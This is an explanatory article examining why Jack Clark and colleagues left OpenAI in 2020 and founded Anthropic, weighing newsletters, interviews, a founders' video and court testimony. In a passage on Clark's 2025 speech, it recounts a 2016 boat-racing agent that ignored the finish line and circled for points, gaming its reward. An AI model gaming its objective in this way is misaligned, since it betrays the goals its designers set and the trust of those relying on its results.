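# Jack Clark's departure from OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, 2020–2021

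## What happened between December 2020 and May 2021

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and a former journalist who has written *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter on AI research and policy, since 2016. He joined OpenAI in 2016, eventually became its policy director, and left in December 2020. About a dozen colleagues left at around the same time, and most of them joined the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei in founding Anthropic. The company announced its launch in May 2021. It has since become one of OpenAI's main rivals, and people still argue about why the group left. Documents from those six months are fairly good evidence of who left, when, and what they left to do, but they contain little about motives.

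### OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) turn out well for humanity. In a 2024 message, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI*, co-founder Greg Brockman recalled that the nonprofit had raised more money than others thought possible but far less than it needed to build the supercomputers it wanted. In 2019 OpenAI therefore became a capped-profit company, in which investors could earn a return up to a limit and the nonprofit kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion, according to *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), a *Financial Times* story on the split.

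In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns from a very large body of text and can then continue any text a user gives it. Tech Brew noted in *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) that people used GPT-3 for everything from email replies to adventure stories, and that it had absorbed the biases of the internet text it learned from. OpenAI soon followed GPT-3 with the API, a paid interface that let outside customers use the model without holding a copy of it. In its year-end update, OpenAI (2020) described the API as its first commercial product.

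### Clark's job, and GPT-2

Clark came to OpenAI from Bloomberg, where he covered Google and AI. In *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, his editor, Barr (2025), recalls telling him that the move was a terrible idea because OpenAI was less than a year old and had no visible source of money apart from Elon Musk. Clark first worked on strategy and communications, and an April 2018 biography in the records of the US House of Representatives lists him as director of both, with a focus on AI policy. By then he also helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field. By August 2019 he was policy director. His OECD biography from those years, *Jack Clark*, describes his work as mainly "policy and safety issues".

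In that job, he is most often associated with the staged release of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and other deceptive text. Instead, it published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size), about 8% of the full model. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, when OpenAI adopted the term "staged release", and one with 774 million in August, according to OpenAI's six-month review. The whole process took nine months, according to *Staged release*, a later post on the practice.

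The pauses between versions gave OpenAI time to look for misuse and gave outside researchers time to test the model. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. But by August OpenAI had monitored for malicious use and found none, and more than five groups had already told the company that they had replicated the model.

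Reactions to OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 were mixed. According to Fortune (2025), many academic researchers thought the risk overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, who had rebuilt an open version of GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for spotting their own output. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI liked the gradual process but questioned "all the fanfare". Clark told the magazine that a field hoping to build AGI will need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody has to create them where none exist. Five years later, in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote more drily of "wild-eyed technologists" who had used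 the model to make "some very confident claims".

### December and January

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, told colleagues at a staff meeting in December 2020 that he was leaving. OpenAI announced his departure on 29 December in a post titled "Organizational update from OpenAI". The company credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction alongside Ilya Sutskever. The post, which did not name Clark, said that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

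That sentence about products is the nearest thing to an explanation in any of the early documents. It is OpenAI's paraphrase of what the departing employees had told the company about their plans, and it includes the word "probably". Many readers guessed from it what the employees had disliked about OpenAI, but neither side had put that in writing.

The rest of the post gives the guess some support. OpenAI also promoted Mira Murati, who had led the API's rollout, to run research, product and partnerships together. She said OpenAI would use its models to improve existing products and build new ones, and would learn about safe deployment by doing so. On that view, commercial products are part of safety work. People who wanted a project with less product development may have disagreed, or may just have preferred research. The personal messages were warm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,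 looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the new group, and Amodei thanked him and said they shared the same goal. OpenAI chose and published all of these remarks, so they are weak evidence of how the two sides got on.

Clark announced his own exit on Twitter, according to a second-hand account. Neel Nanda commented on Kokotajlo's (2020) LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, that Clark and the researcher Chris Olah had tweeted that they were leaving too. Nanda did not quote the tweets.

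On 4 January 2021, Clark told readers of his newsletter about his departure in *Import AI 230*. "I've moved on from OpenAI to work on something new with some colleagues," he wrote, adding that it would be a while before he had much to say about it. He did not name the colleagues or describe the project. He said that in the meantime he would keep researching "AI assessment", meaning ways to measure what AI systems can do, and would work on AI policy with a range of organisations. As co-chair of the AI Index, he would also soon announce its 2021 report. He said the newsletter had always been a personal project and would continue.

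In the notice, Clark gave no reason for leaving and did not criticize OpenAI. The work he listed does not suggest a motive either, such as wanting to change subject, because he was already doing most of it. He had helped with the AI Index since at least 2018, and he often wrote about measurement in the newsletter. In the same issue as the notice, he worried that AI systems had beaten SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, less than two years after its launch, and he called for harder tests.

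### Who left

There is no official list, so the one below combines the companies' announcements with what commenters on LessWrong worked out at the time, partly from LinkedIn profiles.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Exit, and the evidence for it | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | December 2020 (OpenAI's update) | Anthropic, chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | December 2020 (LinkedIn, via a commenter) | Anthropic, president |
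| Jack Clark | Policy director | December 2020 (his newsletter) | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | About the end of 2020 (Twitter, via a commenter) | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | January 2021 (LinkedIn, via a commenter) | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Policy team | February 2021 (LinkedIn, via a commenter) | Anthropic |
| Danny Hernandez | Policy team | Date uncertain | Anthropic |
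| Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann | Technical staff | Date uncertain (the writer Gwern, via a commenter) | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the alignment team | Soon after the first exits (via a commenter) | Alignment Research Center |
| Jacob Jackson | Technical staff | Date uncertain (via a commenter) | Same.energy, his own project |

Press counts of the group differ slightly. AI Business counted the two Amodeis and at least nine others in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, while Tech Brew reported around twelve besides the siblings. Some of the difference is probably because the outlets counted at different times, since people were still moving in February. Barr counts seven co-founders, including Clark.

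The policy rows matter most for Clark's story. The director, at least two members of the team, and the vice-president over safety and policy all left. That was a large part of a small department, so Clark's exit looks less like one man following his friends among the researchers.

Christiano's case suggests that people left OpenAI for different reasons. He led the team working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, and he left to found a separate nonprofit. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session at the end of April 2021, he said that he mainly wanted to return to more theoretical work, for which OpenAI was not the best place. He added that the timing was "not a complete coincidence", though several real coincidences had played a part, and he was reluctant to speak for the others.

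### What outsiders made of it

Observers had little information and drew their own conclusions. Kokotajlo's post on 29 December asked only whether anyone knew what the new project was. In the comments, adamShimi wrote that the exits of Amodei, Olah and Clark made him think OpenAI was having a more negative effect on the risks from AI than he had supposed, and that much now depended on Christiano. When another commenter replied that Christiano had left too, adamShimi wondered what alignment research the company still had. A third pointed out that Jan Leike had just joined to lead that work. The commenters were judging OpenAI by who stayed and who left, which is reasonable for outsiders, but none claimed to know the reasons for the departures.

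Five months later, Scott Alexander, whose blog had many readers interested in AI safety, listed the departures in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For May*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) read out on 21 May. He wrote that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers, including Clark, had left together "for poorly-understood reasons". He placed Dario Amodei at a nonprofit called the Cooperative AI Foundation and did not mention Anthropic, which launched a week later. He warned readers that he had not checked every item. Calling Clark an alignment researcher is a stretch, since he ran policy. The description also oversimplifies what happened to the alignment team. Christiano left it, but none of its members went to Anthropic. The safety people who joined Anthropic came from management and other teams.

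### The launch of Anthropic

Anthropic publicly introduced itself on 28 May 2021 and announced that it had raised $124 million. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic (2021) described itself as "an AI safety and research company" and planned to spend the money on research that needs a lot of computing power. It wanted to make large models more reliable, find ways to see how they work, and build human feedback more closely into their development and use. Dario Amodei expected the company "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", which was consistent with what OpenAI had relayed in December. He also spoke of eventually deploying systems, so the founders had not ruled out products.

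The announcement lists the team's past research, including GPT-3, but doesn't mention OpenAI, government or policy. The only staff it names are Dario and Daniela Amodei.

Anthropic had begun work before its public launch. On launch day, Daniela Amodei tweeted about "what we've been working on this year", a line preserved in the EA Forum's entry on the company, and when Anthropic announced its next funding round, it dated its founding to the start of 2021. That date is within weeks of the departures and is consistent with OpenAI's remark in December that a new project was already in preparation.

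By the end of May 2021, newspapers had publicly explained the split as a conflict, which the announcement had left out. Waters and Kruppa used the word "schism" in their headline and attributed the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment, with tension between research and commercial aims.

Clark published his own announcement three days later, on 31 May, in *Import AI 251*. It began, "In December 2020, I left OpenAI." Since then, he wrote, he had been thinking about AI policy, how to measure and assess AI systems, and how to contribute to AI's development "in an increasingly multi-polar world". As part of that, he had co-founded Anthropic with "a bunch of my most treasured colleagues and collaborators". He was looking to hire technical people who would measure and assess Anthropic's systems, or who would help with policy and increase the information that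 governments have about AI.

The next item in the issue, on a Korean counterpart to GPT-3 from the company Naver, helps explain the phrase about a multi-polar world. Clark headed it "The multi-polar generative model era arrives" and listed similar efforts in China, Russia and France and by the open-source group Eleuther. He expected GPT-3-style models to come soon from many countries and organisations. Elsewhere in the issue he asked readers to help the OECD, the intergovernmental policy body, with a scheme for classifying AI systems, so that public knowledge about them would not be "totally defined by the private sector". He had co-chaired that project for a year and a half, so this work too began while he was at OpenAI.

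These passages give a fair idea of what Clark wanted to do at Anthropic and why he thought it worth doing, but they don't explain why he could not have done it at OpenAI. As in January, he made no complaint and gave no reason for leaving. He gave reasons only later, in his newsletter and in interviews.

### The exit agreements

One possible explanation for the silence emerged in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreements OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the following weeks, sets out the terms. Since at least 2017, the company had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it. The agreement was confidential, so those who signed could not say they had. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, or the right to sell it. Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity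 cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known of the provision. OpenAI then began releasing former employees from the promise.

The post names Clark among more than 500 people who may have signed the non-disparagement agreement. It lists him because he used to work at OpenAI and now has a senior policy job elsewhere, and it offers no evidence that he signed. Kokotajlo, who had asked about the new project in 2020 and later worked at OpenAI, refused to sign when he quit in 2024, and other former employees reported that they were not bound by such an agreement. The threat over equity may not have applied to Clark, since Barr is unsure whether Clark ever had any. Piper thought Anthropic's leaders likely had mutual agreements, in which each side promises not to disparage the other, but did not say which leaders.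 OpenAI's general release did not cover mutual agreements.

It is therefore unknown whether Clark signed. The lack of criticism in his two notices is not evidence of why he left, because a contract may have restrained him, he may have had nothing bad to say, or he may have thought it poor form to criticise a former employer in a newsletter.

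## How Clark has explained the move since

Clark often talks in public about his years at OpenAI, usually with affection, but he says much less about why he left. In essays and interviews between 2024 and 2026, he explained why he went into AI, why the technology frightens him and what he hopes to achieve at Anthropic, but he tended to mention the move without explaining it. The closest thing to a reason comes from a filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders, and the speaker may not have been Clark.

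### The GPT-2 essay

In June 2024 Clark published "GPT2, Five Years On" in his newsletter, an essay on what he and his OpenAI colleagues had got right and wrong in 2019. They had warned of fake news, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. Clark wrote that all of this had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that the harm had so far been smaller than he expected. They had not listed what was probably the most disruptive use, which was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

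He traced part of the error to their having asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Hardly anyone else had OpenAI's skill and money, so large-scale misuse came only with products that were very easy to use, such as ChatGPT. He also thought they had run too few experiments to back up their warnings. They had tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles, for example, but had done nothing similar for impersonation.

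Clark also criticized the staged release. He suspected that more people tried to copy GPT-2 because OpenAI held it back. He doubted that tighter control would have achieved much either. Starting from a public guess that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, he estimated that the same job cost about $250 in 2024. He concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast.

He concluded that in AI policy "a little goes a long way". He preferred promoting a few ideas that make sense in any future to betting on rules designed for one forecast. Because he thought governments seldom give back power, he was "increasingly at odds" with proposals to license AI developers, pause AI development worldwide or make it harder to release large open models. He wrote that strict regulation might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected, but he doubted that supporters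 of such rules had considered the drawbacks.

Clark still thought one recommendation from 2019 was right, that governments should monitor AI's effects on society and measure how capable the systems are becoming. He listed what he had done about it since, including testifying to Congress and helping two Anthropic teams, Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team, which produce evidence for the public.

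Clark gave no reason in the essay for leaving OpenAI. He wrote "we" throughout when describing the mistakes, and he did not blame the company. He presented his doubts about precaution as a change of mind and may well have been keener on it in 2020, so those doubts do not rule out safety as a reason for his leaving. His interest in measurement does not explain the move, since OpenAI itself recommended it in a 2019 publication.

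### What the founders told each other

In December 2024 Anthropic released *Building Anthropic*, a video in which its co-founders discuss how they met and why they started the company. Clark hosted and asked many of the questions. The video is the most useful source on his side of the story, but Anthropic made it about itself, and none of the participants had any reason to press for awkward details.

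It is also hard to tell which remarks are Clark's, because the fullest transcript does not name the speakers. Another labels them by letter but covers only the opening minutes. An article in Entrepreneur quotes Clark by name as the founder who met Dario Amodei in 2015 while trying to interview him, which identifies Clark as the host in the labelled part.

Clark thought the group had come to work closely together at OpenAI by making models bigger. The approach, he said, "kept on eerily working" on one project after another, first GPT-2, then scaling laws (the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and data), then GPT-3. Another founder added, and Clark agreed, that they had done the scaling work within the safety team Amodei started, because they thought forecasting AI's progress would help people take safety seriously.

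He also remembered sitting in an English airport, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles, and messaging Amodei that it worked and might have huge policy implications. Clark recalled that Amodei replied, "Yes." They went on to plan the model's unusual release. Clark said this had been good for them because they did a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" together and then ended up doing "a much larger" one, Anthropic.

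The remark is half-joking, but it is Clark's own account of how one project led to the other. He presents Anthropic as a continuation of work the group had done at OpenAI. Six months earlier he had judged the GPT-2 release doubtful policy, but he could consistently value it here for bringing the team together. OpenAI had allowed the first strange project and put its name to it, however, so the remark does not explain why the group could not do the next one there.

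The founders came closer to that question later in the conversation, after a long discussion of Anthropic's safety rules. One said that none of them had wanted to found a company but that they had felt it was their duty. Another, apparently Daniela Amodei, said that they could not keep doing their work where they were and that "we had to do it by ourselves". Somebody then added that, after GPT-3 and the scaling laws, "we could see it in front of us in 2020". This founder said that if they did not act together soon, "you're gonna hit the point of no return", and that they had to do something to have "any ability to change the environment".

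If Clark said this, his clearest explanation of the move is that he thought the course of AI would soon be set and that he and his colleagues needed their own company to influence it. There is some reason to think he did, since he had linked GPT-3 and scaling laws in much the same way at the start of the conversation. But most of the people at the table could have said it, and the labelled transcript stops well before this point. The safest reading is that the founders tell this story as a group and that Clark, who was present, did not dispute it.

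The founders did not all feel the same way in 2020. One, also unnamed, had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where one could focus on safety, and was "pretty reluctant" to leave. This person doubted that the world would benefit from more AI labs and argued for a long time that the new organisation should be a nonprofit devoted to safety research. The founder decided to leave partly out of trust in Dario and Daniela Amodei. The speaker sounds like one of the researchers rather than Clark, who gives quite different reasons for joining OpenAI.

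A colleague asked Clark how he had decided to leave Bloomberg in 2016 and whether he had felt torn, but nobody asked him the same question about leaving OpenAI in 2020. Clark answered that people should "bet with conviction". He said he had been printing out AI papers and reading them at work and at home, and was sure that "something completely crazy" was happening. He asked Bloomberg to make him a full-time AI reporter on double his salary, knowing it would refuse, then slept on it and resigned the next morning.

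### Interviews and a speech, 2025–2026

Interviewers have generally asked Clark about the future of AI, and several did not ask about the split at all. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded that March, the economist Tyler Cowen introduced Clark as OpenAI's former policy director and then asked him about jobs, government and talking to dolphins. Cowen also asked how any AI company can behave better than the market requires if six or more are competing, a question that matters for anyone who starts a rival company in the name of safety.

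Clark compared AI companies to carmakers whose customers are mostly teenagers asking, "How fast is it? And can I get it in red?" Businesses that run fleets of cars also ask about seat belts and accident rates. Clark expected that AI companies would have to compete on safety too as they found more customers like these businesses. This is a decent argument for founding a company instead of, say, a research institute, because a company that sells safer systems can push its rivals to match them. But Clark made this prediction in 2025 and did not say that he had believed it in 2020. It would justify leaving OpenAI only if he thought OpenAI was unlikely to build safer systems itself.

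Clark gave a more personal account that autumn in a speech at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, which he printed in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He explained why he was both optimistic about AI's progress and "deeply afraid". Some of the fear went back to his time at OpenAI. In December 2016, he and Dario Amodei published a blog post about an AI system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system learned to ignore the finish line and drive in circles, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, because that earned more points. Clark loved the boat, as did Amodei, who said, "It explains the safety problem."

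He also recalled walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei at about the time of the first GPT models. They felt they were "seeing around a corner others didn't know was there", and they were "a little frightened". The next paragraph begins "Years passed" and ends with him phoning Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right." The split happened between these two scenes, and the passage doesn't describe it.

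In the speech, Clark describes being afraid of the technology, a fear he felt at OpenAI and still feels at Anthropic. It could have influenced his decision to leave, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous has good reason to care who builds it and who makes the decisions, but he does not draw that connection himself.

Clark also sounds surer about the future in the speech than he does elsewhere. He told Cowen that he was "a technological pessimist who became an optimist" after repeatedly underestimating AI. In June 2026 he said on Bloomberg's Odd Lots, in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (2026), that he had always expected progress, but not in "the maximalist sense that some of my colleagues did". If that is right, he probably felt less certain in 2020 than the founders' talk of a point of no return suggests. He may have relied on Amodei's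 forecasts more than his own, which would fit the phone calls. Alternatively, later events may have changed how he remembers those years.

Of these interviewers, Tracy Alloway, one of the hosts of that Odd Lots episode, gave Clark the best chance to explain the move. She mentioned his pessimism and his remarks about how strange the times were, then asked, "How do you square that with working at Anthropic," when the company was helping to make these potentially dangerous things happen. Clark explained what he had meant by pessimism. He mentioned OpenAI only as one of the places where he had learned what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that adding computing power to fairly simple systems tends to beat clever specialised designs. The other host then turned to the labour market, and Clark never said why he worked at Anthropic.

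A month earlier, at Oxford, he had said more about how his views on safety had changed. According to a transcript from the Cosmos Institute, its founder, Brendan McCord, reminded him of an old line from *Import AI* that the more seriously people take the case for AI safety, the more willing they become to argue for drastic and even dystopian measures. McCord asked what had moved him away from such arguments. Clark said that with age he had learned how "distributed and emergent" the world is, and how hard it is for any single act to change its course. He now put his hope in "interlocking stacks of different interventions on safety". This goes further than the doubts in the 2024 essay. It also suggests a more modest view of Anthropic than the founders' story does, since it implies that a new company can only be one safety measure among many.

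### "An AI deployment company"

Clark draws his sharpest contrast between the two companies on the "About" page of his Substack newsletter. He calls himself a co-founder of Anthropic, "an AI safety and research company", and the former policy director of OpenAI, "an AI deployment company". Deploying a model means putting it into use, usually as a product. A reader who knows that OpenAI expected the departing group to "focus less on product development" could easily take this as Clark's verdict on the split, that OpenAI sells AI while Anthropic studies how to make it safe.

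The wording doesn't support so strong a reading. Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company" at its launch, so Clark was repeating his employer's standard phrase. His label for OpenAI is also close to that company's longtime description of itself, "an AI research and deployment company". Clark leaves out "research", perhaps as a small dig or perhaps just to shorten the phrase. On his personal website, in a biography from 2024 or later, he calls Anthropic "an AI research company" and doesn't describe OpenAI at all. If he had wanted to stress the difference, he would probably have done so there too.

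The labels are also no guide to what the companies do, since Anthropic sells Claude to businesses and the public, and OpenAI still does research. In the GPT-2 essay, Clark remembered the OpenAI of 2019 as "a then relatively obscure research lab". He does not say there or on the "About" page that he left after OpenAI turned from a research lab into a product company, though a reader could combine the two texts to reach that account, and it may be true.

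### The best case for his account

The strongest version of Clark's account that his own words support is roughly that, by the time of GPT-2, he and Dario Amodei thought they could see where larger models would lead, and the prospect scared them. He believed governments and the public knew too little to respond well. He wanted to work on the problem with colleagues he trusted, who had already tried one odd safety project with him. He thought they could do it in a company that measured its own systems, told outsiders what it found and gave rivals a commercial reason to take safety seriously.

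Almost all of this is a case for building something with these particular people, and much of it would also have supported starting a new team inside OpenAI. It becomes a reason to leave only if OpenAI would not have given the group enough control over how it developed and released its models. The founders' remark about needing to "change the environment" suggests this was so, but Clark does not say it explicitly. Dario Amodei spoke more directly to Fortune (2023) about the concerns with OpenAI that led him to start Anthropic.

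Clark has kept returning to two of the reasons he gave in his 2021 announcement, his treasured colleagues and giving governments more information about AI. In The Ezra Klein Show's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), he argued that AI companies should not be the only ones who can see what AI is doing to the world. He cited the Anthropic Economic Index, which publishes data on the kinds of work people use Claude for. At The Curve he urged the public to "force us" to share such data, which suggests that he does not think a company's good intentions are enough.

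His 2021 expectation of a "multi-polar world" has held up less well. In 2025 he told Cowen that he expected a single-digit number of very large models, with many smaller products built on top of them. Fear and urgency are much more prominent in the later statements than in the two notices of 2021. He may have felt them all along and left them out of a short announcement. But he and the other founders described them only after ChatGPT had made their early bet on scaling look wise, so hindsight may have colored their accounts.

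Clark is also talking about a competitor. Anthropic gains customers, recruits and political goodwill if people believe it began as a safety project, and he has spent years presenting the company to governments. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces the financial motive but leaves their reputations at stake. The story that they founded the company reluctantly, out of duty, deserves some suspicion because it makes them all look good. Clark's criticism of the GPT-2 release is easier to believe because he was criticising his own best-known work.

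Self-interest does not explain everything in these essays and interviews, though. A co-founder who wanted to win customers from OpenAI could have attacked its safety record, and Clark does not. The reason for his restraint is unknown, as it is with the 2021 notices. Those two notices are still the better evidence of what he was thinking in 2020, since he wrote them within months of leaving and before he knew how Anthropic would turn out.

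## What the Amodeis and OpenAI's leaders say

Dario Amodei has explained the split more fully than Clark has, and his account has grown harsher. In 2022 he described leaving as a matter of research focus, but by 2026 he was saying that he had not been able to trust the people he worked for. His sister Daniela's explanation has stayed close to his 2022 account. On OpenAI's side, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever have both answered questions under oath involving the Amodeis, and Sutskever's answers suggest that Dario Amodei left because he wanted more power inside OpenAI than he could get.

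### A research bet

The siblings gave an early joint account in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Daniela Amodei said that seven people had left OpenAI together to make "a focused research bet with a small set of people" who agreed closely about AI research and safety. Because of the pandemic, they had to meet in backyards, masked and six feet apart.

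Dario Amodei said the group thought that scaling would be a big part of the path to AGI, and that safety researchers should plan for that. They had been working on this bet inside a larger organisation, OpenAI, he said, but eventually decided it would be better to have an organisation that was devoted to it "top to bottom" and could make all its strategic decisions with it in mind.

Neither criticised OpenAI's leaders in these answers. Their explanation is sensible, since a group inside a larger company has to compete for computers and staff with colleagues who have other ideas. But almost any founder could say the same about a former employer, and the explanation leaves out why the arrangement at OpenAI stopped working.

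Dario Amodei told much the same story in July 2023, in the interview behind Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, some people at OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues in scaling, and in the need for something beyond scaling to give a model good values. The people who believed both "really trusted each other" and started a company. His explanation now included trust, but only among the people who left.

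### "Don't argue with someone else's vision"

In November 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Dario Amodei why he had left OpenAI. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he rejected two popular theories: that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, which he called "False", and that it objected to commercialization. He pointed out that his team had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI sold, and that he had been involved in selling it. He said he cared about how a company did these things, and whether it was cautious and honest enough to earn trust.

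Amodei's denial does not rule out other disagreements. He also said there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal. Disagreeing over OpenAI's direction, as Waters and Kruppa reported in 2021, is also distinct from opposing the investment. Someone could welcome the money, help to sell the model and still disagree about what the company should do next.

Amodei then said that, in general, it is unproductive to argue with a boss about the boss's vision, even if the boss is wrong. He thought it better to leave with some people you trust, build the company you have in mind, and see whether customers and recruits prefer it. If they do, he argued, rivals will copy the company's practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Clark's comparison with carmakers is a version of the same idea.

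This partly explains why the group did not start a new team inside OpenAI. Amodei thinks an outside competitor can change OpenAI's behaviour more than an employee can. But a new competitor also adds to the commercial pressure on everyone, so the argument works only if customers reward care at least as much as speed.

Amodei told Fridman that he did not want to talk about anyone else's vision, though he had just asked how safety could be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He was less reticent in early 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that OpenAI's leaders had accepted scaling but that the group did not feel they were "taking these things seriously", meaning the safety and use of very powerful models. He declined to go into detail.

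Instead he pointed to Anthropic's later decisions. He said it had funded years of interpretability research with no commercial value and had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, just before ChatGPT came out. If he is right, these decisions are decent evidence that Anthropic has sometimes put safety ahead of sales. They are much weaker evidence about OpenAI in 2020, because they don't show that its leaders had refused to do anything similar.

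### Why running GPT-3 was not enough

Alex Kantrowitz, the host of the Big Technology podcast, raised a good objection with Dario Amodei in July 2025. By then Amodei was saying that the companies he had worked for told recruits a story about having a good impact on the world, and that he had come to see it as "not sincere". In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), Kantrowitz replied that Amodei was clearly talking about OpenAI, where he had run the GPT-3 project and, as Kantrowitz understood it, had half the company's computing power. Someone in that position seemed better placed than anyone to make OpenAI's models safe, and Amodei knew that OpenAI would keep building them without him.

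Amodei agreed that he had held that much computing power for a while. He said his team had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The method had not worked on GPT-1, which was too small. The experience convinced him that safety research and work on more capable models are hard to separate, and that a lot depends on decisions by a company's leaders, such as when to release a model, how to govern the company, how to treat staff and what to tell the outside world. He said many of these are "not things that you control just by training the model".

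This answer is also the most helpful for understanding Clark. If OpenAI's leaders were making bad decisions about releases and public claims, Clark's job would have let him see this more closely than most of the researchers could. But Amodei did not mention him, and Clark did not make this complaint in his own essays and interviews.

Amodei said that anyone working for an insincere and dishonest leader is "just contributing to something bad", however much they achieve technically. Lichtenberg (2025) noted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei did not mention Altman directly.

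### Trust in 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Dario Amodei what had really happened, "beyond the narrative". He replied that the group had disagreed with OpenAI about safety but that this "alone is not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic disagree with him too (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He said it becomes very hard to stay when you feel that people are not honest and that their values are not what they claim, and when you see "disturbing patterns of behavior". He asked why you would argue with people whose vision you do not share and whom you do not trust. He named nobody in that answer, but Bloomberg titled its clip of the exchange *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026).

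In 2022 the explanation was entirely about research direction and safety, but in 2026 Amodei said that disagreements over safety would not have been enough reason to leave. The two versions are compatible, because the research bet could explain what the group wanted to build and distrust could explain why they would not build it at OpenAI. Amodei had hinted at the distrust by 2024, so he did not invent it for Chang.

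By then, though, the two companies had become fierce competitors, and OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023 and then taken him back. That episode made it easier to question his honesty in public and may have affected how Amodei remembered 2020. A non-disparagement agreement could have kept Amodei quiet in the early years, but it is unknown whether he signed one. He described no specific act of dishonesty to Kantrowitz or Chang when he explained why he left, so the charge is hard to check or rebut.

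### Daniela Amodei and Clark's probable manager

In 2026, a student at Stanford's business school asked Daniela Amodei why she and her brother had started Anthropic. She said that the founders were "running towards something, versus running away from something" (McDowell, 2026). They wanted an organisation that put safety and responsibility first, and it had come to seem easier to create one outside OpenAI. They made it a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' interests with a wider mission. She came closest to criticism when she said that the founders had looked at their old environment and thought, "it's not quite this."

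Her account barely changed between 2022 and 2026, which is some reason to think it is her real view. It is hard to reconcile with what her brother told Chang in the same year, since people who leave because their leaders are dishonest are running away from something. She may just be more diplomatic, and the sips of water suggest she knew the question was delicate. The siblings may also have had somewhat different reasons for leaving.

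Daniela Amodei also said that she and Dario had managed all the other founders at OpenAI, and that she thought each had reported to one or both of them. In that answer she gave the first names of four of the five others, omitting Clark. She had earlier called all five engineers or researchers, which does not fit Clark, so she may have been thinking mainly of the other four. But Clark directed policy and she was vice-president of safety and policy, so he very likely reported to her.

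If so, Clark's manager was leaving when he was, and staying would have meant working for someone new. Clark has not given this ordinary reason for leaving, but it fits well with the warmth he showed towards his colleagues in his 2021 announcement.

### Altman and Brockman

When Dario Amodei left, Altman publicly wished the group well. In May 2026, Altman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused him and Greg Brockman of turning OpenAI's charity into a business for their own gain. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about people who had accused him of dishonesty, including both Amodeis. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* said Altman tried to evade these questions by asking for specific testimony and saying he was unaware of some of the allegations. When Molo asked whether business associates thought Altman had misled them, Altman said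 he could not answer for other people.

Altman eventually defended himself, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He also rejected the assessments of four former colleagues and board members, not including the Amodeis, who had testified that he had lied to or misled them.

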